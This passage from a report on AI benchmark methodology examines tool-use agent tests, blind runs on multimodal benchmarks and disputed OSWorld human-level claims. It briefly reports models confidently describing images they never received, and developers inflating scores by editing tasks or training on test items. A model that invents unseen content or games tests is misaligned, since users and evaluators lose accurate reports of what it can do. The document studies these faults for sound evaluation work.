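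Sierra now regards the original question, whether a model can act as a reliable customer service agent, as "table stakes." Sierra's *Hyper-𝜏-bench* tests whether a model can build such an agent from a company's records. Claude Opus 5, working alone, built agents that passed 23.9% of the tasks. When the same class of model worked with an engineer who knew the business well, the agents passed 82.2%.

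A forecaster drawing a trend through these results must choose carefully which ones to include. In the March 2026 release, Sierra corrected some old tasks, including ones with the wrong expected actions. In December 2025, the Princeton leaderboard *TAU-bench Airline* removed all results from one scaffold because the scaffold's worked examples included tasks from the test.

### Tools that share a protocol, and models as judges

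The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way for a program to describe its tools to a model, which lets testers connect a model to many real services at once. *MCP-Atlas* (2026) describes a benchmark of 1,000 tasks that uses 36 real MCP servers with 220 tools. Each task includes plausible tools that the agent doesn't need, so the agent has to find the right tools and chain them. A typical task takes three to six calls.

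Such a task often ends with only an answer and no database to inspect. Scale AI, the company that runs the benchmark, therefore splits each reference answer into claims and has a language model give the agent 1, 0.5 or 0 for each. An agent passes if its answer is correct enough overall. Pass rate and average credit can give very different scores. In earlier results from Scale AI, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 62.3% of tasks but covered 78.5% of the claims, and GPT-4o passed 7.2% but covered 28.5%.

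The top pass rate has risen from 62.3% to 83.6%, but better models may account for only part of the rise. In April 2026, Scale AI upgraded the judge, began retrying calls after temporary errors, and replaced a limit of 20 turns with a budget of 100 calls. It re-scored every model on the leaderboard, so the current scores are comparable with each other, but a trend line from old scores to new ones would partly reflect the change in rules.

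A model acting as judge can accept correct answers in unexpected wording, but its verdicts can vary. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran one agent 23 times on LiveMCPBench, another MCP benchmark, whose default judge writes new criteria for each task on every run. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8% and averaged 69.4%. Some of that spread came from the agent, which also behaved differently from run to run. With a threshold of 70%, a developer could reach the milestone just by repeating the test until a run scored high enough.

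The same researchers had three experts read the full record of 496 attempts across four benchmarks. The experts disagreed with the official verdict on 92 of them, or 18.5%. The rate was 9.8% on τ²-Bench, 13.5% on MCP-Atlas, 20.0% on BFCL and 30.5% on LiveMCPBench. Each rate comes from a single agent, and another agent might expose different faults. The researchers had some reason to look for problems, because their paper also introduces a competing benchmark, but the individual cases they describe are convincing.

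Such errors put a ceiling on the score. Of the 112 attempts checked on τ²-Bench, 8 were correct but marked as failures. If every correct solution to those 8 tasks would be marked as a failure, a perfect agent could score at most 104 out of 112, or about 93%. No agent could then reach a 95% milestone.

### Averages hide consistency

Two agents that both average 60% on a set of tasks would tie on a leaderboard of averages, even if Agent A always solves the same 60% of tasks and never solves the rest, while Agent B solves every task with probability 0.6, independently on each attempt.

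Yao and colleagues proposed a measure that separates them. They define pass^k (read "pass hat k") as the chance that all $k$ attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. If an agent solves task $i$ with probability $p_i$ and there are $N$ tasks, then

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i^{\,k}.$$

For eight attempts, Agent A gets $0.6 \times 1^8 + 0.4 \times 0^8 = 60\%$, and Agent B gets $0.6^8 \approx 1.7\%$. Any agent that averages 60% must fall within that range if its attempts are independent. In 2024, GPT-4o averaged about 61% on the shop tasks and had a pass^8 of just under 25%. It fell between the two agents, solving some tasks reliably and many others only some of the time.

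The similar-looking pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. It reverses the order of the two agents, giving A 60% and B $1 - 0.4^8 \approx 99.9\%$. This measure is sensible if somebody can easily tell which attempt succeeded, as when a programmer runs each version of a program against tests and keeps the one that works, but it makes little sense for a customer who gets only one attempt.

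To estimate pass^k, testers run each task $n \ge k$ times and count the successes $c$. For each task, they calculate the share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts that contain only successes, $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, and then average these shares over the tasks. With 6 successes in 10 attempts and $k = 2$, the estimate for a task is $15/45 \approx 33\%$. Squaring the 60% success rate would give 36%, but this method overestimates pass^k on average.

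Microsoft's ThinkingBox-Bench, which also uses MCP servers, has a real pair of models much like A and B. Microsoft ran each model 20 times on 507 business tasks:

| Model | Average success | At least one success in 20 | All 20 succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.9% | 70.0% | 13.8% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 37.7% | 84.2% | 3.2% |

Claude and Kimi have nearly the same average success rate, but Claude succeeded every time on 70 tasks and Kimi on only 16. Kimi succeeded at least once on 72 more tasks than Claude did. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts τ²-Bench to Southeast Asian languages, measures consistency by dividing pass^k by average success, with $k = 3$. Over 20 attempts, the same ratio is 0.36 for Claude and 0.08 for Kimi.

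Pass^8 is the chance of handling the *same* request correctly eight times, not the chance of serving eight customers in a row without a mistake. If eight customers bring requests drawn at random from the whole set, Agent A's chance of satisfying all of them is also $0.6^8$, or 1.7%. A's advantage is that its failures are predictable. A company can find out which 40% of requests A can't handle and send those to a person, whereas B might fail on any request.

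Grading mistakes also distort pass^k more than they distort an average. If a judge wrongly fails 2% of correct attempts at random, a perfect agent's average drops to 98%, but its pass^20 drops to $0.98^{20} \approx 67\%$.

### Uneven performance on a simulated phone

Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MobilePA-Bench*, tested 14 models on a simulated phone with 212 tools for things like messages, calendars and settings. They gave each of the 1,040 tool use tasks a fixed method of grading before testing any model. Where the task required particular operations, they checked the calls. Where several routes were valid, they checked the final state, and for things like asking a necessary question they checked the agent's behavior. They sorted the tasks into five kinds:

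| Kind of tool use | Tasks | Mean of 14 models |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking what the user is referring to, and the current state | 73 | 87.3% |
| Handling corrections and changes of plan | 117 | 81.0% |
| Choosing the tool and filling in its arguments | 377 | 72.1% |
| Doing steps in the right order when one depends on another | 249 | 70.3% |
| Recognising limits and recovering from errors | 224 | 70.1% |

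Tracking references and state was the easiest kind, though it sounds like it belongs to the most demanding of the four grades, while filling in arguments sounds like the simplest. The four grades therefore describe what a task involves rather than a fixed order of difficulty. Zhu and colleagues didn't calibrate difficulty across the kinds, and harder questions about references might have reversed the result. Gaps between kinds can be larger still within a single model. Qwen-3.8-Max scored 93.2% on tracking references and 59.8% on limits and errors.

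The overall average depends on how many tasks of each kind the benchmark contains. The 14 models average 73.3% on tool use when every task counts equally and 76.2% when each of the five kinds counts equally. If the threshold were 75%, the choice of weighting would determine whether the average model had reached it.

The choice of which step to grade would also affect the result. In another part of the benchmark, models had to load written instructions for a routine before carrying it out. Gemini 3.6 Flash loaded suitable instructions in time on 98.5% of tasks, but both loaded them and finished the job on only 68.5%. The models worked entirely through structured tools in a simulation, so these results are weak evidence of whether they could do the same jobs by tapping on a real screen.

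### Fitting the test to the question

A workable rule is to start with who will use the agent and how a failure would harm them. The test should include every grade of tool use they will depend on. The grader should check whatever would cause that harm if it were wrong, and the scoring rule should count failures as those users would experience them.

| Question | Tasks | What to grade | How to score |
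|---|---|---|---|
| Will the model's calls work with my software? | Single calls and choices among my own tools, including cases where none fits | Form, then a trial run | Average, with each kind of task reported separately |
| Can it find a solution if I check its attempts? | Chains of calls | End state | pass@k, with $k$ set by how many attempts I would check |
| Can it research a question with unfamiliar tools? | Choices and chains, with irrelevant tools present | Claims in the answer, and whether they came from the tools | Average of several complete runs |
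| Can it deal with customers unsupervised? | Conversations in which records change | End state, plus what it told the customer and whether it asked first | pass^k, alongside the average |

For example, a shop that wants an agent to handle returns without staff could write 200 realistic requests, run each one eight times and set the milestone at a pass^8 of 90%. An agent that always fails the same 20 requests and passes the rest could meet it with an average success rate of 90%, but an agent that is equally likely to fail on any request would need an average of about 98.7%, since $0.987^8 \approx 0.90$. Before running the test, the shop should have people check a sample of the grader's verdicts. If the grader is wrong as often as the ones Vaghasiya and colleagues examined, a result near 90% won't show whether the agent has reached the milestone.

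## Checking that the test measures the ability: multimodal perception

A test can measure the wrong ability even when the grader marks every answer correctly. Test validity is the extent to which a score reflects the ability people take it to show. Tests of multimodal perception allow an unusually simple validity check called a blind run, in which evaluators ask the same questions without the images and see how far the score falls.

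### Answering without looking

A model that answers "yellow" to "What color is the banana?" will usually be right whether or not it has the picture. Models learn such associations from ordinary text. They can also answer correctly without the picture because the wrong options are implausible, or because the test's questions and answers were in their training data.

In an early dataset, Visual Question Answering (VQA), the wording of a question often gave away the answer. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions starting "What sport is," and "2" to 39% of those starting "How many." Answering "yes" to every question starting "Do you see a" would have gotten 87% of those questions right. People had written the questions while looking at the images, so they rarely asked about an object, such as a clock tower, that wasn't in the picture.

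Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, rebalanced the data, and the new version became the standard in 2017. They showed workers 24 similar images and asked them to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. For 22% of the questions, the workers couldn't find one. A model given only the question scored 48.2% on the old data and 41.4% on the new, while the best model with images fell from 60.4% to 54.2%. The advantage of having the image stayed at 12 to 13 points, which suggests that the lost points had come from language patterns. When the researchers retrained both models on a similar amount of balanced data, the advantage grew to almost 15 points.

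### MMMU and MMMU-Pro

Later tests used harder questions. *MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) contains about 11,500 questions from college exams, quizzes and textbooks in 30 subjects, with images such as diagrams, sheet music and medical scans. OpenAI's GPT-4V scored 55.7%. As a human baseline, 90 college seniors answered questions in their own subjects with textbooks at hand and scored from 76.2% to 88.6%.

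Many of the questions didn't need the image. One asked for the five stages of a virus infecting a bacterium, which were labeled in a figure. A text-only model replied that it couldn't see the image, but it gave the standard order (attachment, penetration and so on) and picked the right option. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o could answer 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice validation questions without the images.

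Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *MMMU-Pro*, made three changes. They first gave the questions to four text-only models, ten times each, and discarded any question that at least three of the models usually got right. Next, they raised the number of options from four to as many as ten, and reviewers dropped more questions that had little to do with their images. Finally, they made a second copy of the test in which the question itself is part of a screenshot or photo, so the model has to read it. GPT-4o's score fell at each step:

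| Version | GPT-4o | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| MMMU validation set | 69.1% | 22.1% |
| After filtering, usually four options | 64.7% | 24.9% |
| Usually ten options | 54.0% | 12.8% |
| Ten options, question inside the image | 49.7% | 12.4% |

The official MMMU-Pro score is the average of the last two rows. Across the models tested, it was 16.8 to 26.9 points below the MMMU score.

Some of the drop in GPT-4o's score from four options to ten comes from fewer lucky guesses. If the model either knew an answer or guessed at random, its score of 64.7% with four options means that it knew about 53% of the answers, and it would have scored about 58% with ten. It actually scored 54.0%, so the new options probably included some tempting wrong answers.

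MMMU-Pro is now close to saturation. *MMMU-Pro Benchmark*, from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, lists GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon at 89% each. Vals AI's *MMMU Pro* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 90.64% and marks the benchmark as archived. These scores are above the top human figure of 85.4%, but Yue and colleagues estimated that figure from students' answers to the original MMMU, without having anyone take MMMU-Pro.

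### Blind runs on newer models

A filter is only as good as the models that do the filtering. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, tested four leading models on six benchmarks and found that they kept 70–80% of their scores, on average, when the images were gone. They then removed every question that GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3 Pro had answered correctly blind, which left about a quarter of each of three benchmarks. GPT-5.1's results were:

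| Benchmark | With images | Blind | With images, remaining questions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (four options) | 76.0% | 47.9% | 67.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 65.5% | 43.9% | 41.1% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 61.5% | 43.8% | 15.4% |

On MMMU-Pro, the model could evidently use the images. It got two-thirds of the remaining questions right, and neither it nor the other two models had answered any of them correctly without the images. A high score without images shows a fault in the test, but doesn't prove that the model can't use them.

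The microscopy result is stranger, because random guessing among five options would score 20%. The likely reason is that removing the questions with helpful wording leaves many with misleading wording, which the model follows even when it has the image. The method also discards good questions. If three models guess independently among four options, at least one will be right on $1 - 0.75^3 \approx 58\%$ of the questions that need the image. Asadi and colleagues recommend using the remaining questions only to compare the models used for the filtering.

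Repeating the blind run helps separate luck from real shortcuts. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a blind model attempted each of 522 visual tasks three times. It passed 67 at least once but only 4 every time, so most of its successes were lucky guesses on questions with two possible answers.

How models respond when the image is missing also depends on the instructions. When they weren't told it was missing, leading models confidently described the nonexistent image more than 60% of the time. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that there was no image and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks in the table. A blind run that asks for guesses can therefore underestimate how well a model can answer from the text alone.

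A well-run blind test shows what a model can already answer without visual input, but not what it could learn to answer that way. Brown and colleagues trained a text-only model on four-fifths of a test's questions and answers, scored it on the rest, and rotated the held-out fifth until the model had attempted every question. On VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding from video, this training raised the score from 24.7% to 42.7%. More than half of that test's counting questions had the answer "2." On MMMU, the same training made almost no difference, so models that answer its questions blind probably rely on general knowledge.

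A model that learns patterns like those in VSI-Bench can appear to improve at perception. When the researchers trained a video model on 10,000 questions made from the same templates, its score rose from 36.7% to 57.1%, but its score without the video also rose, from 25.9% to 44.7%. A forecaster who saw only the first pair of scores would have recorded a 20-point gain in spatial vision, even though the advantage from having the video grew by less than 2 points. In a more extreme case, Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the images. On held-out questions, it beat every leading multimodal model and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

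### How much perception is in a score of 70%?

Suppose a model scores 70% on a four-option test with images and 45% without them. Because the model does much better than chance without the images, 45% is a better baseline than the 25% expected from guessing when estimating how often it can see what it needs to. The usual correction for guessing uses the 25% baseline and lowers the score from 70% to 60%, because $(0.70 - 0.25)/(1 - 0.25) = 0.60$.

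Let $v$ be the share of questions for which the model gets the answer from the image. If it does as well on the others as it does blind, then

$$0.70 = v + (1 - v) \times 0.45, \qquad v = \frac{0.70 - 0.45}{1 - 0.45} \approx 0.45.$$

That this equals the blind score is a coincidence. The calculation assumes three things:

- The image either gives the model the answer or makes no difference, so it never misleads.
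- Clues in the text are just as useful to the model when the image is there.
- The questions it can answer by looking are no easier to answer blind than the others.

The third assumption is the most doubtful, since questions whose answers are easy to see are often also easy to answer without seeing. Without this assumption, $v$ could be anywhere from 25% to 70%. At the low end, the model sees the answer only on questions it would otherwise get wrong. At the high end, it sees the answer on every question it gets right, including the 45% it could have answered anyway. The test results are consistent with both cases, and the only direct evidence of perception is the 25-point gain.

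Real results can be similar. *VMMU* (2025), a benchmark based on Vietnamese exams, reports that commercial models averaged 51.5% without the images, about 21 points lower than with them. The same correction gives 44%.

Testers should also keep the results for each question. On a test of 100 questions, a gain of 25 points could mean that the image helped on 25 questions and hurt on none, or that it helped on 33 and hurt on 8. The second result shows that the model uses the images more but sometimes misreads them.

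### Basic vision

Another approach is to use questions that require almost no knowledge. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) contains 388 puzzles of the kind found in children's books, such as following a tangled line or finding two identical shapes. Sixteen adults averaged 94.1%. In January 2026 the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%, and GPT-5.2 scored 34.4%. Gemini had scored 92.8% on MMMU, so a milestone based on college exams would have greatly overstated its visual perception. On a set of 20 puzzles, most models did worse than the average three-year-old, though this comparison is rough because the set was small and all the children came from one school population.

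*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives newer results for eight models on 2,876 questions. It includes only questions that were clear, had a single answer that the image supported, couldn't be answered from the text alone, and were solved independently by three people. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 65.6% of the questions in at least one of three attempts. It scored 84.0% on tracing lines but only 27.5% on counting, which was still the highest counting score of the eight models.

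Some of the mistakes look like the old habit of relying on familiar words instead of the image. In one image, a speech bubble contains the nonsense word "cirto," and four models, including Astra, read it as "grito," Spanish for "shout," on every attempt. An agent with this fault could look at a misspelled name in a spreadsheet and report that it was correct.

These scores don't show how often models misread ordinary images, because Su and colleagues also removed questions that models had already mastered. Some of the remaining questions are easy only for patient people. One requires counting 106 rings of a particular color. People could also zoom in on the original images, while some models received resized ones. The results are good evidence that models still have particular weaknesses, but they don't show that models are below human level in general.

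### Finding things on a screen

An agent that operates a computer needs a narrower kind of perception. Given a screenshot and an instruction such as "switch to weekly view in the calendar," it has to find where to click. The usual scoring rule, described in *GUI-Libra* (2026), counts a click as correct if it falls inside a box around the target.

The first test of this kind, ScreenSpot, had fairly large targets, averaging 2.01% of the screen. *ScreenSpot-Pro* (2025) describes a harder one, with screenshots from 23 professional programs and targets that average 0.07% of the screen. On a display of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels, a target that size would be a square about 76 pixels wide. A random click would almost never hit it, so luck adds much less than in a multiple-choice test. Knowing where programs usually put their menus might still help a model that can't see the screenshot a little.

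Scores have risen quickly. In October 2025, *GUI-Spotlight* (2025) reported 52.8% for a small specialised model, better than other models of its size. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 87.3% for Claude Fable 5 and 92.7% for Astra, all without tools. The lack of tools matters because a zoom tool would make the targets larger. The set of tasks may also vary slightly, since *GUI-Actor* (2025) counts 1,581 and *GUI-Libra* counts 1,555.

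A model can therefore be excellent at finding buttons and poor at counting. Its score on finding buttons is more relevant to operating a computer, while its counting score is the one to check if it will be used to count stock from photographs.

### Failing to see and failing to reason

A model can answer a question about an image wrongly because it misread the image or because it reasoned badly about what the image shows. Yue and colleagues examined 150 of GPT-4V's mistakes on MMMU and attributed 35% to perception, 29% to missing knowledge and 26% to reasoning. Reasoning accounted for 46% of 60 GPT-4o mistakes on the version of MMMU-Pro that puts the question inside the image. Classifying mistakes this way probably relies heavily on the models' explanations, which are weak evidence because models can write equally convincing explanations about images they never received.

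It is safer to build the separation into the test. For a bar chart of monthly sales, a tester could use four versions:

| What the model gets | What the tester asks | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| The chart | "What were the sales in each month?" | Seeing |
| The correct figures as text | "Which month had the largest percentage rise?" | Reasoning |
| The chart | "Which month had the largest percentage rise?" | Both |
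| Neither | "Which month had the largest percentage rise?" | Shortcuts |

A model that fails the first version but passes the second has trouble with perception, while one that passes the first but fails the second has trouble with reasoning. A model that passes both but fails the third can read the figures and work with them separately, but has trouble doing the two together. The first version should ask for every figure that the third one needs, since reading one bar correctly is easier than reading twelve.

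The second version works only if the text contains everything relevant. When Yue and colleagues gave text-only models automatic captions or text extracted from the images, their MMMU scores hardly improved. The models may have reasoned badly, but the captions may also have left out details they needed.

MMMU-Pro isolates one part of visual perception, reading the question, by moving the question into the image. This lowered GPT-4o's score by about 4 points and LLaVA-OneVision-72B's by 14. Yet when Yue and colleagues asked the models to copy out the text, GPT-4o's copies were 92.3% similar to the original and LLaVA's 87.8%. Asking the models to copy the question before answering made almost no difference. Poor reading therefore seems to explain only part of LLaVA's drop, and the model apparently also had trouble using what it had read.

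### Checks before declaring a perception milestone

1. Confirm that the images reached the model, and at what resolution. A model that never received them may describe them anyway.
2. Run every question blind several times, with the usual prompt and again with a request to guess. Report the higher blind score next to the score with images.
3. Compare the blind score with what a constant answer would get. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) found that many of the blind scores that held up came from models repeating one common answer.
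4. Remove the question and leave the image and the options, as *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026) did for a Polish benchmark. A high score means that the options give the answer away.
5. If the questions come from templates, train a text-only model on some of them and test it on the rest.
6. Have people answer the same questions from the same images, with the same freedom to zoom.
7. Report each kind of perception separately, and test reasoning on its own if the questions require it.

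Misread screens are the main remaining error in office tasks, so a useful milestone for the household budget would be reading figures correctly. A tester could make 300 pairs of spreadsheet screenshots in which one figure differs, such as a rent of 1,540 in one and 1,450 in the other, and ask the model for that figure. The model would get credit for a pair only if it read both correctly. If it ignored the image and gave its most likely answer, it would answer the same way for both screenshots and fail every pair. The tester could set the threshold at 98% of pairs and use screenshots at the resolution the agent will receive in use.

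## Deciding whether the milestone has been reached: computer operation

The milestone "AI can operate a computer as well as people can" has at least four defensible dates, even though the OSWorld benchmark comes with a human score (72.36%) and a program does the grading. Three companies announced results above the human score between October 2025 and March 2026, but their test conditions differed, and nobody had agreed beforehand which conditions would count.

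### The test and the people behind the baseline

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 369 tasks on virtual machines running Ubuntu, with ordinary programs such as Chrome, LibreOffice and the image editor GIMP. The agent often starts partway through a piece of work, with files already open. When it stops, a script checks the final state of the machine, for example whether Amazon's cookies are gone from the browser. As in τ-bench, the agent can reach the correct end state by any route.

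Thirty of the tasks are impossible, for instance because the software no longer has the feature in question, and the right response is to declare them infeasible. A program that declared every task infeasible would have scored 8.1%, higher than the scores of 21 of the 26 combinations of model and input that Xie and colleagues tried in 2024. The best score, 12.24%, came from GPT-4 given only a text description of the windows and buttons (an accessibility tree). The best score from screenshots alone was 5.8%.

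The human participants were computer science students with basic software skills who hadn't seen the tasks or the programs before. They completed 267 of the 369 tasks (72.36%), taking a median of just under two minutes per task. An agent that matches them is as good as a bright newcomer to LibreOffice or GIMP on short jobs, which is a useful standard but well below what people can do. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) shows that a person can score 100% with enough time and care: two graduate students worked out a sequence of actions for each of the 369 tasks, checked each other's work, and got every sequence past the grader.

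The baseline is also too imprecise for arguments about decimals. If one treats the 369 tasks as a random sample of similar tasks, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7236 \times 0.2764}{369}} \approx 0.023,$$

which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 68% to 77%.

### Repairing the graders

By mid-2025, companies had reported about 300 problems with OSWorld, and a team of about ten people spent two months fixing them. XLANG Lab, which maintains the test, describes what it found in *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025). Some websites had changed (Speedtest.net had dropped the export button that one task required), and others blocked the agents as robots. Some instructions had several reasonable readings. One request to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document didn't specify what to do with the empty line between them, and the grader should have accepted either choice.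 At least one task treated as impossible, changing the background of the code editor VS Code, could be done by installing an extension.

The team mostly changed the graders rather than the tasks, to keep old and new scores roughly comparable. But it kept the human score of 72.36% from the original study. If the old graders rejected some of the students' correct answers, the same students would score higher on the repaired test, and 72.36% is slightly too low a target.

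The repairs also changed who runs the test. Developers had been running OSWorld on their own machines, and some had modified the tasks to get higher scores. XLANG Lab began running submitted agents itself and publishing the results as verified. According to XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* page, trusted institutions can instead send in records of their own runs, so the label doesn't guarantee that XLANG Lab ran the test. Developers may also leave out eight tasks that depend on Google Drive, which reduces the test to 361 tasks. In July 2025 the best verified system scored 60.8%.

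### Who passed 72.36% first?

The earliest of the three claims comes from AGI, Inc.'s *The World's Most Capable Computer Agent* (2025), which reports 76.26% as of 23 October. The company counted 274.52 points out of 360 (some tasks give partial credit), which matches neither the full test nor the permitted short version. Counting the nine missing tasks as failures would still give 74.4%, so the omission does not matter here.

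The agent's training is a bigger problem. AGI, Inc. trained it on "hundreds of thousands of synthetic and OSWorld tasks" and doesn't say that it excluded the ones in the test. The students had never seen the test tasks, so an agent that had practiced on them could outscore the students without being better at operating a computer.

In December, Simular (2025) announced 72.6% and called its Agent S the first system to pass the human level. The margin is less than one task. Simular's method runs several agents on each task and selects one attempt. This is a fair way to earn the score if the selection doesn't use the grader's verdicts, because the user then gets a single result of the quality the score suggests. But each attempt needs its own copy of the computer. This is easy when the task is editing a spreadsheet, but risky with a live mailbox, where ten attempts could send the same email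 ten times.

According to the website Future Humanism, OpenAI reported 75% for GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026. GPT-5.4 is a general-purpose model, so the result suggests that operating a computer had become one of many things such a model could do. But Future Humanism is a secondary source, and the step limit and number of attempts are unconfirmed.

Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official verified results as of 7 August, helps to sort this out. It includes Simular's result but neither AGI, Inc.'s nor GPT-5.4's. It also includes systems that passed the baseline with less publicity:

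| Date | System | Score | Steps allowed | Attempts per task | Extra access | Who stands behind the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 Oct 2025 | AGI, Inc.'s OSAgent | 76.3% | Not stated | Not stated | Optional macros, practice on OSWorld tasks | AGI, Inc. |
| 11 Dec 2025 | Simular's Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 | 72.6% | 100 | Best of 10 | Running code | XLANG Lab |
| 25 Feb 2026 | Lenovo's HIPPO Agent with Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 100 | 1 | Running code | XLANG Lab |
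| 5 Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 75% | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | OpenAI |
| 20 Apr 2026 | Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 | 73.1% | 100 | 1 | None | XLANG Lab |
| 20 Apr 2026 | H Company's Holo3 | 80.4% (mean of two runs) | 100 | 1 | None | XLANG Lab |

The date of the milestone then depends on the rule:

| Rule | First reached |
|---|---|
| Any published claim | 23 October 2025 |
| Verified result, any number of attempts | 11 December 2025 |
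| Verified result, one attempt per task | 25 February 2026 |
| Verified result, one attempt, no code | 20 April 2026 |
| The same, and above 77%, the top of the baseline's confidence interval | 20 April 2026 |
| Verified result within 15 steps, the limit in the original tests | Not by 7 August 2026 |

A bet that AI would reach human-level computer operation by the end of 2025 would have won under the first two rules and lost under the other four.

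The last rule, the 15-step limit, is a poor one because most developers now submit runs of 100 steps, so the newest models don't have a 15-step result. The highest verified score at 15 steps is 64.2%. The limit also leaves almost no room for mistakes on spreadsheet tasks, where the action sequences that students wrote for Abhyankar and colleagues average 13.6 steps.

The best single date is probably 20 April 2026. Holo3 worked from the screen with one attempt per task, and it scored high enough that the baseline's imprecision matters little. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had missed the baseline by about one task on 8 March, so the date depends on luck as well as on the rules. Holo3 also reached only the level of newcomers to the software, which is much less than most people would understand by "as well as people can."

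### How much of a score comes from the scaffold

With a limit of 100 steps, OpenAI's o3 completed 23.0% of the OSWorld-Verified tasks on its own and 56.0% inside a Simular scaffold. Anyone who had tested only the bare model in July 2025 would have badly underestimated what people could already do with it.

Four scaffolds built on Claude Opus 4.5, each with one attempt and 100 steps, scored 66.0%, 67.1%, 74.5% and 76.3%. The human baseline is in the middle of that range, so whether Opus 4.5 had reached it depends on the scaffold. The ability to run code can't explain all of the spread, because the scaffold that scored 66.0% could run code and the one that scored 67.1% couldn't.

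Allowing more steps raises a model's score only if the model can use them. According to Yutori's copy of the results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. The older Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained nothing from going from 50 steps to 100, scoring 35.8% and then 35.6%.

ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar games, provides a cleaner case, because the better scaffold gave GPT-6 Astra no new tools and only preserved its hidden reasoning as well as its notes. The scores of 62.7% and 99.9% mentioned earlier come from different settings for how much the model reasons. The results that ARC Prize published allow a comparison at the same setting:

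| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Losing its reasoning between moves evidently held the model back in the standard scaffold (middle column). When the reasoning is preserved (right-hand column), effort makes almost no difference. The middle column alone would suggest that the games demand a great deal of reasoning and that the model still fails more than a third of the test at its best. Preserving the reasoning was also cheaper, at about $19,000 for the best run against $26,000.

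The 99.9% figure seems fairer for comparing the model with people, even though Fortune (2026) attributed it to a "souped-up harness," as if the model had outside help. A person playing the same game also remembers what they were thinking a minute ago. The standard scaffold is better for comparing models from different companies because it gives every model the same simple interface. ARC Prize now reports both scores, clearly labeled.

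A milestone about what AI systems can do should count the best result from any scaffold that meets the rules, while a milestone about a particular model should name the scaffold. A safety team that wants to rule out an ability needs to try several scaffolds, because a weak one can reduce a model's measured performance by more than half.

### Slow successes

Changing two paragraphs to double spacing takes a typical computer user less than 30 seconds. Abhyankar and colleagues found that a computer-using agent took 12 minutes. On a larger set of 37 OSWorld tasks, an agent spent 75% to 94% of its time on calls to the model to plan the next step or reflect on the last one. Later steps could take three times as long as early ones, because each call included the history of all earlier steps.

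To give credit for efficiency, the researchers multiplied each success by the ratio of necessary steps to steps taken. If $r_i$ is 1 when the agent completes task $i$ and 0 otherwise, $e_i$ is the number of steps in the students' sequence, and $a_i$ is the number the agent took, the average over $n$ tasks is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\,\frac{e_i}{a_i}.$$

An agent that completes a 6-step task in 12 steps gets half credit. This weighting reversed the order of the top two agents. ByteDance's UI-TARS-1.5 had the higher success rate, 42.5% against 41.4% for Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5, but after weighting it scored 23.7% and Agent S2 scored 28.2%. The leading agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary.

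Those agents date from the first half of 2025, and speed is a weaker objection now. In an office test from December 2026, GPT-6 Astra needed about 1.5 minutes per task. The comparison with 12 minutes is rough, because the newer figure covers only the time to generate the model's output and the tasks are different. A milestone should still include a time limit if people will be waiting for the result, though the limit hardly matters for work that runs overnight.

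### OSWorld 2.0 and the two ways of scoring it

In June 2026, when Claude Opus 4.8 was scoring 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, XLANG Lab and its collaborators released a much harder test. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes its 108 tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as the old test's tasks. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim by reading the company's policy, collecting receipts from emails and bank records, and finding an employee's details in an earlier report. While it is working, a new email arrives that changes the claim. The agent also has to notice an inconsistency and ask the user about it before submitting.

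Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, defines the two scores clearly. Binary accuracy is the percentage of tasks for which every checkpoint passes, and the partial score is the average fraction of checkpoints passed per task. At launch, the best models did much better on the second than on the first:

| Model, up to 500 steps | Binary accuracy | Partial score | Cost per task |
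|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | about $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | about $34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | about $26 |

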